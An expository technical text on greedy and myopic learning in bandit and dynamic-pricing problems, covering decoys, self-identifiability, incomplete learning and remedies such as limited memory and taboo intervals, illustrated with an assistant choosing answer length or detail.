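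$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\big)$$

With a good learning algorithm, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ on any given problem. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

A greedy learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the highest average rating so far. Suppose an assistant learns this way whether to give detailed or brief answers, and that 70% of users approve of detailed answers and 60% approve of brief ones. The first two ratings, one for each style, can come out in four ways.

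| Detailed answer | Brief answer | Probability | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 0.42 | Either style may win |
| Approved | Not approved | 0.28 | Gives only detailed answers |
| Not approved | Approved | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Gives only brief answers |
| Not approved | Not approved | 0.12 | Picks at random until a style wins approval, then gives only that style |

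In the third case, detailed answers have an average of 0 from their single rating. The average for brief answers starts at 1 and may fall, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one approval. The assistant therefore never gives another detailed answer. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows that, with any number of options, if at least one succeeds on its first try, the greedy learner permanently drops every option that failed on its first try.

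The overall chance of settling on the worse style is higher than 18%. If both first tries fail, brief answers are the first to get approval with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. This case adds 5.5 percentage points. The assistant can also settle on brief answers after both first tries succeed, if detailed answers then fail unusually often.

Each brief answer gets 0.1 fewer approvals on average than a detailed one would, so an assistant that has settled on brief answers loses about 100,000 approvals in a million conversations. By then its log contains a million ratings of brief answers and one rating of a detailed answer. Its estimate for brief answers is almost exactly right, and new ratings keep confirming it, but its estimate for detailed answers stays at 0% instead of 70% because it collects no more ratings of them.

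A greedy learner may never correct an underestimate, but it tends to correct overestimates. If brief answers had looked too good at first, the assistant would have given many of them, and their ratings would have brought the estimate down to 60%.

A system that always picks its best guess can do very well or very badly, depending on luck. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The system has an 81% chance of choosing the better option every time after its first tries, but at least a 1% chance of failing to find it.

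### Starting with more ratings

An operator could try each style more often before letting the system choose greedily. With ten tries of each style, the chance that all ten detailed answers fail is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. But *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that much milder bad luck can make the system stop trying the better option. This happens if the better option starts with a somewhat low average and the worse option's average stays above that level from then on.

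In the example, the chance that at most four of the ten detailed answers win approval is 4.7%. The chance that the average for brief answers never drops below 50%, however many the assistant gives, is

$$1-\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\frac13$$

The two events are independent, and the probability that both occur is about 1.6%. If they do, detailed answers average 40% or less and brief ones always average at least 50%, so the assistant never gives another detailed answer. This outcome is more than 2,000 times as likely as ten failures in a row.

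Let $N_0$ be the number of initial tries of each option and $\Delta$ the gap between the two options' true averages. If $\Delta$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability of never choosing the better option again is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so quadrupling the initial tries only halves this lower bound. The bound starts to fall much faster once $N_0$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$, which is 100 tries for a gap of 10 percentage points and 10,000 for a gap of 1 point.

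### Decoys and self-identifiability

The assistant in these examples learns about each style separately. Real systems also use reactions to one answer to predict reactions to others, which might correct a low estimate of an answer that started badly. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determine exactly when it does, for any finite set of assumptions about how rewards are related.

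In the paper's setting, a learner chooses among $K$ answers. An account of users' preferences is a function $f$ that gives each answer $a$ an average reward $f(a)$ between 0 and 1. The true account, $f^*$, is unknown, but the learner is given a finite set $\mathcal F$ of possible accounts that includes it. For example, if similar answers are known to earn similar rewards, $\mathcal F$ contains only accounts in which they do. Each account has a single best answer. Each rating equals the answer's true average reward plus normally distributed noise with variance 1.

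The learner starts with warm-up data, which are ratings of answers that it did not choose itself. In every later round, it finds the account that fits all ratings so far with the least squared error, and gives the answer that is best under that account:

$$f_t=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{s<t}\big(f(a_s)-r_s\big)^2,\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a f_t(a)$$

Here $r_s$ is the rating in round $s$. Suppose brief answers truly earn 0.6 and detailed ones 0.8, and $\mathcal F$ contains only the two accounts in this table.

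| | Brief | Detailed | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account | 0.6 | 0.8 | Detailed |
| Decoy | 0.6 | 0.4 | Brief |

A learner that adopts the second account will give brief answers. These will earn 0.6 on average, exactly as the account predicts, so the learner has no reason to abandon it. Slivkins and colleagues call such an account a decoy. Formally, if $a^*$ is the truly best answer and $a_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the best answer under the account $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$, then $f_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a decoy when

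$$f_{\mathrm{dec}}(a_{\mathrm{dec}})=f^*(a_{\mathrm{dec}})<f^*(a^*)$$

In the opposite case, an inferior answer is self-identifiable, which means that knowing its true reward is enough to show that it is inferior. This happens when no account in $\mathcal F$ that gives the answer that reward makes it the best one. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior answers are. Brief answers in the example are not self-identifiable, because they could still be best with a reward of 0.6.

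A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If some inferior answer is not self-identifiable, then under some account that answer has the correct reward and also ranks first, and that account is a decoy. Conversely, if a decoy exists, the answer that ranks first under it is not self-identifiable.

The same set $\mathcal F$ may allow a decoy in one world and not in another. If detailed answers truly earned 0.4, they would be worse than brief ones, and a greedy learner could tell this from their reward. It would therefore always end up choosing brief answers. With this $\mathcal F$, a greedy learner can fail only if detailed answers are better than brief ones.

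### When the greedy learner fails

The theorem has two halves. If the problem is self-identifiable, then for any warm-up data of $T_0$ rounds, the greedy learner's expected regret after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)]\le T_0+\left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference, other than zero, between the true reward of an answer and its reward under another possible account.

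To prove this, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the learner has given some inferior answer many times. The answer's average rating is then within $\Gamma/2$ of its true reward. Any account that assigns the answer a different reward fits these ratings badly and has a larger total error than the true account, so the best-fitting account must give the answer its true reward. By self-identifiability, the answer is not the best one under that account, so the learner does not choose it again. The number of times the learner can give each inferior answer grows only with the logarithm of $t$.

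The other half concerns problems with a decoy. If the warm-up data consist of one rating of each answer, then with some probability $p_{\mathrm{dec}}>0$ the learner gives the decoy's favourite answer in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

$$(t-T_0)\;p_{\mathrm{dec}}\;\big(f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_{\mathrm{dec}})\big)$$

which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof combines two independent events. In the first, the warm-up ratings of all the other answers happen to fall close to what the decoy predicts. In the second, the average rating of the decoy's favourite answer stays close to its true reward forever. Together they make the decoy the best-fitting account in every round. The learner keeps giving the same answer, so it collects no ratings that could count against the decoy.

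In the case with only two possible accounts, both predict a rating of 0.6 for brief answers, so only ratings of detailed answers can distinguish them. If the single warm-up rating of a detailed answer is below 0.6, it is closer to the decoy's prediction of 0.4 than to the true account's 0.8, and the learner gives brief answers forever. With the noise in this setting, this happens about 42% of the time. Even a learner that starts with detailed answers will switch permanently to brief ones if the average rating for detailed answers ever drops below 0.6.

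Now suppose the learner is also given the fact that the two true averages sum to 1.4. This rules out the decoy, whose rewards sum to 1.0. Once the learner has enough ratings to establish that brief answers earn 0.6, it can calculate that detailed ones earn 0.8, and it switches to them. The same reasoning works for any two unequal rewards that sum to 1.4, because one must be below 0.7 and the other above it.

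Operators will rarely know such a sum, but the example shows that knowledge helps only when it lets the learner infer something about the better answer from ratings of the worse one. Slivkins and colleagues prove that, in that case, every algorithm that stops choosing an answer once the data show it to be inferior also avoids regret that grows in proportion to time, so the success is not specific to greedy choice.

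The theorem leaves open how often a greedy learner fails in practice. The probability $p_{\mathrm{dec}}$ may be tiny. The general lower bound is

$$p_{\mathrm{dec}}\ge e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is now measured from the decoy instead of the true account. With two styles and $\Gamma=0.1$, the exponent is a constant times 200, so the guaranteed probability could be negligible. The actual probability can be much higher, as the 42% in the two-account example shows.

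The result also depends on the warm-up data. In the theorem, a learner fails if it does badly with even one amount of warm-up data, however well it does with others, and the proof uses one rating per answer. An operator who begins with thousands of ratings of every style cannot use this theorem to estimate the risk.

Approval rates can take any value, so a finite set of accounts is a simplification. For infinite sets, Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar but incomplete result. The greedy learner succeeds if knowing an inferior answer's reward to within some margin $\varepsilon$ is enough to identify the answer as inferior. In the example with a known sum of 1.4, rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 allow a margin of almost 0.1. Rewards of 0.69 and 0.71 allow only about 0.01, which makes the bound on regret about 100 times as large, since the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

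The finite theorem also extends to learners that observe more than a rating. A decoy must then predict the whole distribution of what the learner observes when it gives the answer that would be best if the decoy were true. If users who receive brief answers ask for more detail more often than they would if the decoy were true, their messages can show that the decoy is false.

### Assumptions that leave decoys in place

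Slivkins and colleagues examined several common assumptions about how rewards are related. They found decoys for almost all problems under each one, except in special cases such as when the best answer lies at the edge of the range.

One assumption is that similar answers earn similar rewards. A smoothness condition of this kind, applied to users, narrowed the bounds on policies that the log did not fully cover. It does not protect a greedy learner. Let $d(a,a')$ be the largest difference in reward that the assumption allows between two answers. Take any inferior answer $a$ with a reward above zero, and suppose that rewards fall away from it as fast as the assumption permits:

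$$f_{\mathrm{dec}}(a')=\max\{0,\;f^*(a)-d(a,a')\}$$

This account is a decoy because it is smooth enough, has $a$ as its best answer and gives $a$ the correct reward. For example, suppose that length runs from 0 to 1 and approval can change by at most 10 percentage points for each 0.1 of length. If answers of length 0.2 win 60% approval, approval may actually rise to 80% at length 0.6, while in the decoy it falls to 20%. Smoothness limits how much approval can change with length, but it doesn't determine whether longer answers are better or worse.

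Knowing the shape of the reward curve doesn't help either. Suppose approval follows a parabola in length whose curvature the learner already knows:

$$f(a)=c-(a-\mu)^2$$

The learner only has to find the best length $\mu$ and the approval $c$ at that length. If the true values are $\mu=0.6$ and $c=0.8$, answers of length 0.2 earn $0.8-0.4^2=0.64$. A parabola that peaks at length 0.2 with a height of 0.64 gives the same reward there, so it is a decoy. To tell the two curves apart, the learner would have to give answers of another length and see whether approval rises or falls. Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials of higher degree.

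In linear problems, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's qualities. Suppose answers are detailed (+1) or brief (−1), and warm (+1) or neutral (−1), with true weights of 0.5 for detail and 0.2 for warmth. Detailed, warm answers are best, with a score of 0.7, while detailed, neutral ones score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the weights were instead 0.2 and −0.1, detailed, neutral answers would still score 0.3 but would be the best. A learner that gives only detailed, neutral answers can learn only the difference between the weights, which is 0.3 in both cases. An analyst has the same problem when two qualities always occur together in a log. When the reward also depends on the user, linear problems can be free of decoys if users are varied enough, but if the reward is assumed only to be smooth, almost all problems still have decoys.

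Getting stuck matters less if the learner is likely to settle on an option nearly as good as the best one. Jedor and colleagues prove that greedy learning has low regret when many options are close to the best, because at least one of them will probably keep a high average. A greedy learner may settle on a good option while learners that explore are still trying others. In one setting with a continuous range of options, the guarantee for greedy learning was better than that of a standard exploring algorithm for about the first 12,000 rounds. An assistant with hundreds of nearly equivalent styles might therefore please users without exploring, but it would not learn how the styles it dropped compare with the one it kept. The result also does not help if only one or two unusual styles are much better than the rest.

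### Optimism and pessimism about uncertain options

Banihashem and colleagues consider learners that take uncertainty into account but don't deliberately explore. Their model was inspired by online reviews. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier ratings of two products, and choose one. People who always choose the product with the highest average behave exactly like a greedy learner. Others may adjust the average of a product that has $n$ ratings by any amount up to

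$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}}$$

in either direction. The constant $\eta$ determines the width of the confidence interval around each average. Optimists add the full margin and pessimists subtract it.

Suppose an assistant has given 10 detailed answers, 70% of which users approved, and 1,000 brief ones, 60% of which they approved. With $\eta=1$, the margin is 0.32 for the detailed answers and 0.03 for the brief ones.

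| Rule | Score for detailed | Score for brief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.57 | Brief |
| Greedy | 0.70 | 0.60 | Detailed |
| Optimistic | 1.00 (the maximum) | 0.63 | Detailed |

The main theorem covers every rule that keeps its scores within these margins, including random ones and mixtures of optimism and pessimism. If the gap between the options is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, then the probability that nobody chooses the better option after the initial data is at least

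$$\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{1+\eta}{N_0}}\;e^{-O(\eta)}$$

The theorem requires enough initial ratings for the confidence intervals to be reasonably narrow, and average rewards that are not too close to 0 or 1. Wider margins can make failure much rarer, but for any fixed $\eta$ the probability of failure stays above zero however long learning continues, so expected regret still grows in proportion to time. To avoid this, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, uses optimism of this size. When all learners are optimistic, regret has a proven upper bound in which the risk of failure also shrinks exponentially with $\eta$, so the lower bound cannot be improved by much.

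Pessimism does not help. If everyone is pessimistic, the lower bound on the probability of failure is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the same as for greedy learners, however strong the pessimism. The option with fewer ratings gets the larger penalty, so people are less likely to choose it again. As long as nobody chooses it, its penalty stays the same, while the penalty on the familiar option shrinks with every new rating.

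Worst-case reasoning limits the possible loss when an operator chooses a policy using a fixed log. But when a system is still learning, worst-case reasoning also prevents it from collecting the ratings that would reduce its uncertainty.

Simulations showed the same pattern. Each learner chose between two options with average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.51 and 0.49, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. Many runs ended with the learner choosing only the worse option. This was more common with greedy learners than with optimistic ones, and most common with pessimistic ones. Stronger optimism reduced these failures but did not eliminate them, even in runs of 10,000 rounds.

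Even if only a small, random share of people are optimists, they will eventually try the better option often enough for the others to see its value in the ratings. With a small but constant share of extreme optimists, regret grows only logarithmically.

Another result in the paper covers learners that begin with beliefs instead of ratings. Suppose an operator expects 70% approval for brief answers and 55% for detailed ones, and these beliefs are well calibrated. A system that always picks the style with the highest expected approval, updating its beliefs as ratings arrive, will then never try detailed answers with a probability of at least

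$$0.70-0.55=0.15$$

The proof uses the expected lead of brief answers, which starts at 0.15. Each update may raise or lower the lead, but its average stays the same. If the system ever tries a detailed answer, the lead must have fallen to zero or below by then. If it never does, the lead can be at most 1. For the average to remain 0.15, the probability that the system never tries a detailed answer must be at least 0.15. This holds even if ratings of brief answers are informative about detailed ones. In some of these cases detailed answers are worse, and the system loses nothing by not trying them. But if the system's beliefs leave a reasonable chance that detailed answers are very good, regardless of how good brief ones are, expected regret still grows in proportion to time.

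Language models can learn to act greedily. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models to play bandit games of 300 rounds. Training lowered their regret, but the trained models settled sooner into exploiting what they had learned and permanently abandoned the best option more often than the original model did.

### Users who try several times

People who use an assistant have their own reasons to experiment. They often make several attempts at the same task. For example, someone who wants a good picture or CV may try different prompts and keep the best result. If people share their experiences, even a little experimentation by each person might be enough for everyone.

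*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that users can fail to learn which of two options is better even when each user makes several choices and plans them together. In the model, each user sees the results of all earlier users, then makes $m$ choices in a row to maximise their own expected benefit, which may depend on the total of their results, the best one or the worst one. Each attempt has a small cost, and users can skip attempts. For any fixed $m$ and any starting beliefs of a standard type that favour one option, there is a positive probability that the other option is better by a clear margin but users try it only a limited number of times. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

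A short series of attempts can make up for only a limited amount of bad evidence. Suppose users start as if they had seen one approval and one disapproval of detailed answers, so they expect 50% approval. After three early failures, they expect 1/5, or 20%. Even if a user with three attempts began with two successful detailed answers, the estimate would rise only to 3/7, or 43%. If users expect 60% approval for brief answers, this user has no reason to start with a detailed one, and neither does the next user, who sees the same history. This can happen even if detailed answers truly succeed 80% of the time, although the probability of three failures in a row is then only 0.8%.

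The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, and the researchers leave open how fast the true probability falls. They also identify cases in which users explore enough. If each option always gives the same result and users care only about the better of two attempts, the first user will try both, and everyone will then know which is better. With random results, learning also succeeds if users care only about their best result, attempts carry no penalty and nobody can skip one. After a success, a user gains nothing from the remaining attempts, so they choose at random and keep producing evidence about both options. This exploration stops if users can skip attempts and do so whenever another one wouldn't benefit them.

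## How estimates can settle on a wrong value for good

An assistant that chooses between two styles can drop the better one for good after a few unlucky ratings. Estimates can also settle on a wrong value when the setting is on a continuous scale, such as a price or the length of an answer. Each new estimate shifts the setting a little, which keeps some variation in the log, but the shifts can shrink to nothing while the estimate is still wrong. This is called incomplete learning, in which a learner's estimates converge to a wrong value where its own choices no longer produce the evidence that would correct them. Much of the research concerns pricing, where the price corresponds to the assistant's answer and a sale corresponds to approval.

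### A price at which two models agree

Suppose a seller offers a product to one customer after another and can change the price $p$ each time. The product costs nothing to make. The seller knows that the chance of a sale is either $1-0.5p$ (model 1) or $0.52-0.1p$ (model 2), but doesn't know which one. Under model 1, nobody buys at 2.00 or more.

| Price | Sales, model 1 | Sales, model 2 | Revenue per customer, model 1 | Revenue per customer, model 2 |
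|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1.20 | 40% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2.60 | 0% | 26% | 0 | 0.676 |

The best price is 1.00 under model 1 and 2.60 under model 2. A seller who gives model 1 a probability of 7/12 expects, at prices up to 2.00, a revenue per customer of

$$p\left[\tfrac{7}{12}(1-0.5p)+\tfrac{5}{12}(0.52-0.1p)\right]=0.8p-\tfrac13p^2$$

which is highest at 1.20. Higher prices, at which only model 2 allows sales, have a lower expected revenue. So the seller charges 1.20, where both models predict 40% sales. Neither a sale nor a refusal favours either model, so the probability stays at 7/12 and the price stays at 1.20. If model 2 is true, the seller loses 0.196 per customer, or 29% of the possible revenue, however many customers come.

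An assistant can get stuck in the same way by compromising. Suppose length runs from 0 to 1, and approval is $0.8-(x-0.2)^2$ if users like short answers and $0.8-(x-0.8)^2$ if they like long ones. An assistant that assigns the two cases equal probability will choose the middle length, 0.5. Approval there is 71% in both cases, so ratings of its answers can never reveal which is true, although the right length would get 80% approval. Unlike a learner misled by a decoy, this assistant remains uncertain, and the length it chooses is not the best in either case.

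### How beliefs drift to the uninformative price

A seller is unlikely to start with a belief of exactly 7/12, but *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows that sellers who start elsewhere can end up there. The paper's seller updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. This is called myopic pricing because it ignores what the seller could learn from a price. When both demand models are linear and an uninformative belief of this kind exists, the seller's belief can approach it from either side but never cross it.

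This makes it possible to calculate the chance of getting stuck. Suppose the seller in the example starts by giving each model a probability of 1/2. The probability of model 2 can fall towards 5/12 but never below it, so if model 1 is true, the seller can never become sure of it and always ends at 5/12. If model 2 is true, the probability ends at either 5/12 or 1. Let $s$ be the chance that it ends at 5/12. Under Bayes' rule, the average final belief must equal the starting belief, so

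$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{12}+\tfrac12\left[s\cdot\tfrac{5}{12}+(1-s)\cdot1\right]$$

which gives $s=5/7$. The price therefore settles at 1.20 about 71% of the time when 2.60 would be best. It always settles there when 1.00 would be best, but that mistake costs only 0.02 per customer.

Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who stops learning in this way loses revenue in proportion to the number of customers, unless the uninformative price is also the best one. In simulations of a linear example, myopic pricing had lost revenue equal to the ideal revenue from 14.5 customers after 250 customers, and from 27.4 after 500.

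In another of the researchers' examples, with S-shaped demand curves, the loss levelled off at about 3.8. The uninformative price was 0.95, but the seller never charged it because the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changed. But most examples in their numerical experiments with several families of demand models had an uninformative price at which the seller could get stuck.

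They also tested two small changes to the myopic rule, both of which keep the total loss bounded however many customers come. One forbids prices close to the uninformative price. The other has the seller charge a fixed experimental price whenever the belief is close to the uninformative belief. With well-chosen settings, the seller in the linear example lost the equivalent of about 7 customers' revenue under the first change, and about 4 over 2,000 customers under the second. But the seller has to know the uninformative price, which is easy with two candidate models and much harder with many.

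### Estimate, act, repeat

Many systems keep a single best estimate instead of probabilities for several models. They estimate an unknown quantity, act as if the estimate were certainly correct, record the response and estimate again. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove that this loop can converge to a false value. In their simplest model, the response in period $t$ is

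$$y_t=\theta x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ is the setting the learner chose, $\theta$ is the unknown strength of its effect and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. For an assistant, $x$ could be the length added to a standard answer, and $\theta$ the approval gained per unit of added length. The learner estimates $\theta$ by least squares from all past data:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_{s\le t}x_sy_s}{\sum_{s\le t}x_s^2}$$

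The assistant then uses a fixed rule to choose the next setting. In the main example, the rule is $x=\hat\theta-1$, which would make sense if added length had a drawback of its own. If the estimate is 1, the assistant adds nothing and gives the standard answer. The user's response is then pure noise, whatever $\theta$ is, and the formula leaves the estimate at 1.

The sum of squares in the denominator measures how much information the learner has gathered. The estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to 1 if it stays finite. Movement towards 1 reinforces itself, because an estimate near 1 leads to a setting near 0, which produces little information, so the next estimate hardly changes. If the true $\theta$ is 2.5, the correct setting is 1.5, and each period there adds 2.25 to the sum. At a setting of 0.01, each period adds 0.0001, so the learner needs 22,500 periods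 to gather as much information as it would in one period at the correct setting.

Keskin and Zeevi simulated this example 2,000 times, with $\theta=2.5$ and noise with a standard deviation of 3. In 20% of the runs, the estimate had settled near 1 after 10,000 periods and was still there after 30,000.

Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, showed that a learner using repeated least squares can converge to the highest or lowest setting allowed, even when the right setting is elsewhere. This disproved what simulations in the 1970s had suggested, that such a learner would always find the right setting, for example the drug dose that keeps patients' responses at a target. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended the proof to prices.

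Suppose that average demand is $10-p$, so the best price is 5, and that the seller may charge at most 8. The seller first tries prices of 4 and 7. Average demand at these prices is 6 and 3, but by bad luck the seller sells only 2.9 and 2.2. The line through these two points is much too flat. It puts the best price at about 8.2, so the seller charges 8, where the line predicts sales of 1.97. True demand at 8 averages 2, so new sales seem to confirm the line. Unless noise in later sales changes the estimate enough, the seller keeps charging 8 and earns an average of 16 per period instead of 25.

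den Boer and Zwart concede that the probability of this outcome may be very small, and that a manager who saw it would simply raise the limit. However, their simulations suggest that prices can also settle at wrong values inside the range. Keskin and Zeevi's example has no limits at all on the setting, so removing limits doesn't solve the problem.

How much harm a wrong estimate does depends on the goal. In the drug example, if the learner settles on a dose inside the permitted range and responses match its predictions, the responses must be on target, even if its estimates are wrong. A seller whose sales match the predictions knows only that the estimated line is right at the current price, and another price might earn more. Similarly, an operator can tell from the log whether the assistant has reached a goal of 75% approval, but not whether it has reached the highest approval possible.

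### Changing tastes and shorter memories

Users' tastes change, and $\theta$ changes with them, but Keskin and Zeevi show that a stuck estimate often stays stuck anyway. In one simulation, $\theta$ rose slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fell back in a repeating cycle. In 20% of runs, the estimate still settled near 1. When $\theta$ instead followed a random walk, which can keep returning to values near 1, the share rose to 45%. At a setting near 0, the response hardly depends on $\theta$, so the learner cannot detect the change unless it varies the setting.

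A steady drift in $\theta$ away from the false value does help. When $\theta$ rose from about 3.4 to 9.6 over 10,000 periods, the estimate followed it in more than 96% of runs. The effect of the setting grew relative to the noise, so estimates rarely came near 1. But the theorem behind this result requires the effect to grow without limit, and users' liking for longer answers is unlikely to do that.

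The researchers' own remedy is to limit the learner's memory. The learner holds one setting for a block of periods, estimates $\theta$ from that block alone, and then chooses the next setting by the usual rule. The block lasts longer when its setting is less informative. In the simple model, its length $w$ must be at least

$$w\ge\frac{\nu\log(\tau+w)}{x^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of periods before the block and $\nu$ is a constant. An estimate based on continuous noise will almost never equal exactly 1, so every block provides some information, and the rule makes the learner wait until it has enough. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the learner then avoids incomplete learning whenever $\theta$ is fixed at any value other than the uninformative one. In simulations of the original example, over 95% of runs ended within 5% of the true value.

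The learner never departs from its best estimate to experiment, but it may have to wait a long time. In the simulations, $\nu$ was 250 and the first block lasted 200 periods. Later blocks typically lasted several hundred to over a thousand periods. If the first estimate had been 1.1, the setting would have been 0.1 and the next block would have lasted more than 300,000 periods. The method also needs the setting to differ at least slightly from the uninformative one. If an operator rounds answer lengths so that every small adjustment produces the same standard answer, waiting longer will not help.

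### Keeping a minimum of variation

den Boer and Zwart prevent the variation from disappearing too quickly. When demand is a straight line with unknown height and slope, a price equal to the average of all earlier prices leaves the estimated slope unchanged. Their seller therefore charges the price that currently looks best, unless it lies too close to that average. In that case, the seller picks the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average. The interval shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the variance of the prices charged so far satisfies

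$$\mathrm{Var}(p)_t\ge c\,t^{\alpha-1}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is slightly above 1/2. With $c=1$ and $\alpha$ close to 1/2, the seller must stay about 0.22 away from the average after 100 periods, but only 0.07 away after 10,000. The required variance falls towards zero, so prices can converge to the best one. But the total squared deviation, $t$ times the variance, keeps growing, so the estimates keep improving.

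A larger $\alpha$ improves the estimates but keeps prices further from the best guess. After $T$ periods, the total revenue lost is at most of order

$$T^{\alpha}+T^{1-\alpha}\log T$$

The first term is the cost of the variation and the second is the cost of estimation errors. With $\alpha$ just above 1/2, the loss grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, whereas a stuck seller's loss grows in proportion to $T$. In simulations with six types of demand, the method lost between 0.2% and 5% of the possible revenue over 1,000 periods.

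A seller can learn the effect of its own price by varying it only if its estimate accounts for other influences on demand. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers who ignore each other's prices. If their prices move together, the effect of the rival's price distorts each seller's estimate of how customers react to its own. An assistant's operator could similarly misjudge how users react to the assistant's longer answers if a competitor's answers became longer at the same time.

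Some cases need much less experimentation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) examines an online retailer that bids for advertising. If the retailer bids zero, it learns nothing more about clicks, but a single positive bid is enough to restart learning.

Existing knowledge can also reduce the loss from experimenting. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, prove that the smallest achievable loss over $T$ sales periods grows like $\sqrt T$ if the seller knows nothing about a linear demand curve, but only like $\log T$ if the seller already knows average demand at one price. Their example is a bank that has charged the same interest rate for a long time, so it knows well how customers respond to that rate but may not know how they would respond to others. A cautious assistant's operator similarly has millions of ratings at one length. If approval changed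 with length along a straight line, the old log would give one point on the line, and ratings at any other length would give the slope. Real approval curves may bend, so the operator would probably need to try several lengths.

According to the same paper, price experiments do not seem very common in practice, and a Boston Consulting Group report found myopic pricing in many industries.

### Stopping on purpose

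A learner may stop experimenting before it finds the best option even if, unlike a myopic learner, it fully accounts for the value of information. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed this for a seller choosing among a fixed set of prices. The seller follows the optimal plan for maximising discounted revenue, where revenue counts for less the later it arrives. Experimenting costs money now and pays off later, so at some point the expected benefit may no longer cover the cost.

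Suppose an assistant knows that 60% of users approve of brief answers. Detailed answers would win either 80% or 40% approval, and the assistant gives the higher figure a probability of $\pi$. Each conversation counts for 90% as much as the one before. Giving only brief answers is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. To find the most that a detailed answer could be worth, suppose that a single try would reveal the truth. The try itself has an expected approval of $0.4+0.4\pi$, and all later conversations together count for 9 times as much as the current one. The total is

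$$(0.4+0.4\pi)+9(0.6+0.2\pi)=5.8+2.2\pi$$

This is below 6 if $\pi$ is less than 1/11, or about 9%. A real rating gives much less than full information, so the assistant should stop trying detailed answers by then, if not sooner. Starting from even odds, three disapprovals in a row reduce $\pi$ to 1/28. If detailed answers would in fact win 80% approval, the probability of three disapprovals in a row is $0.2^3$, so even the optimal learner permanently gives up on the better style at least 0.8% of the time.

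Estimates can settle on a wrong value even when the setting can vary continuously. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, allowed the seller to charge any price in a range and assumed that one of two linear demand models was true, as in the example with prices of 1.00 and 2.60. For some pairs of models, even a seller who follows the policy that maximizes expected discounted profit has a positive probability of never learning which model is true.

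An operator can therefore have good reason to stop experimenting while its users' preferences remain unknown. The more the operator discounts the future, the stronger that reason is. If each conversation counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, the 9% threshold in the example falls to 0.1%. An operator with a million conversations a day should discount far less than that per conversation, so impatience alone would rarely justify stopping early. The calculation also reflects the operator's priorities, which may not match its users'. At a discount of 10% per conversation, the hundredth user from now counts for less than 1/37,000 as much as the current one, though both would benefit equally from a better answer.

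## When learning succeeds without deliberate experiments

A system stops learning when its answers no longer vary in ways that could correct its estimates. But answers can vary without deliberate experiments, because users differ from one another, some training methods draw answers at random, and operators replace old models with new ones. Several theorems show that such variation can be enough for learning, under conditions that an assistant only partly meets.

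### Users who differ enough

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that a greedy system can learn as fast as the best exploring algorithms if its users are varied enough. In the paper's model, the system observes a vector $x$ of features for each user, and each style of answer $i$ has unknown weights $\beta_i$. The average reaction to style $i$ is the weighted sum $x^\top\beta_i$. The greedy system estimates the weights from past reactions and gives each user the style with the highest predicted reaction.

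Suppose the only feature is expertise, $x$, which runs from −1 for novices to 1 for experts, and users rate answers from −1 to 1. Detailed answers get an average rating of $0.5x$ and brief ones $-0.3x$, so experts should get detailed answers and novices brief ones. The system has to estimate the two weights, 0.5 and −0.3, and its initial estimates are in the wrong order, so it gives detailed answers to novices and brief ones to experts. Novices at −0.8 rate the detailed answers −0.4 on average, which implies a weight of 0.5. Experts at 0.8 rate the brief answers −0.24 on average, which implies a weight of −0.3. With enough ratings, the estimates end up in the right order and the system swaps the styles.

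The system recovers because every possible pair of estimates makes each style look better for half of the users, so it never stops giving either one. Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity:

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top\,\mathbf 1\{x^\top u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ge\lambda_0>0\quad\text{for every vector } u$$

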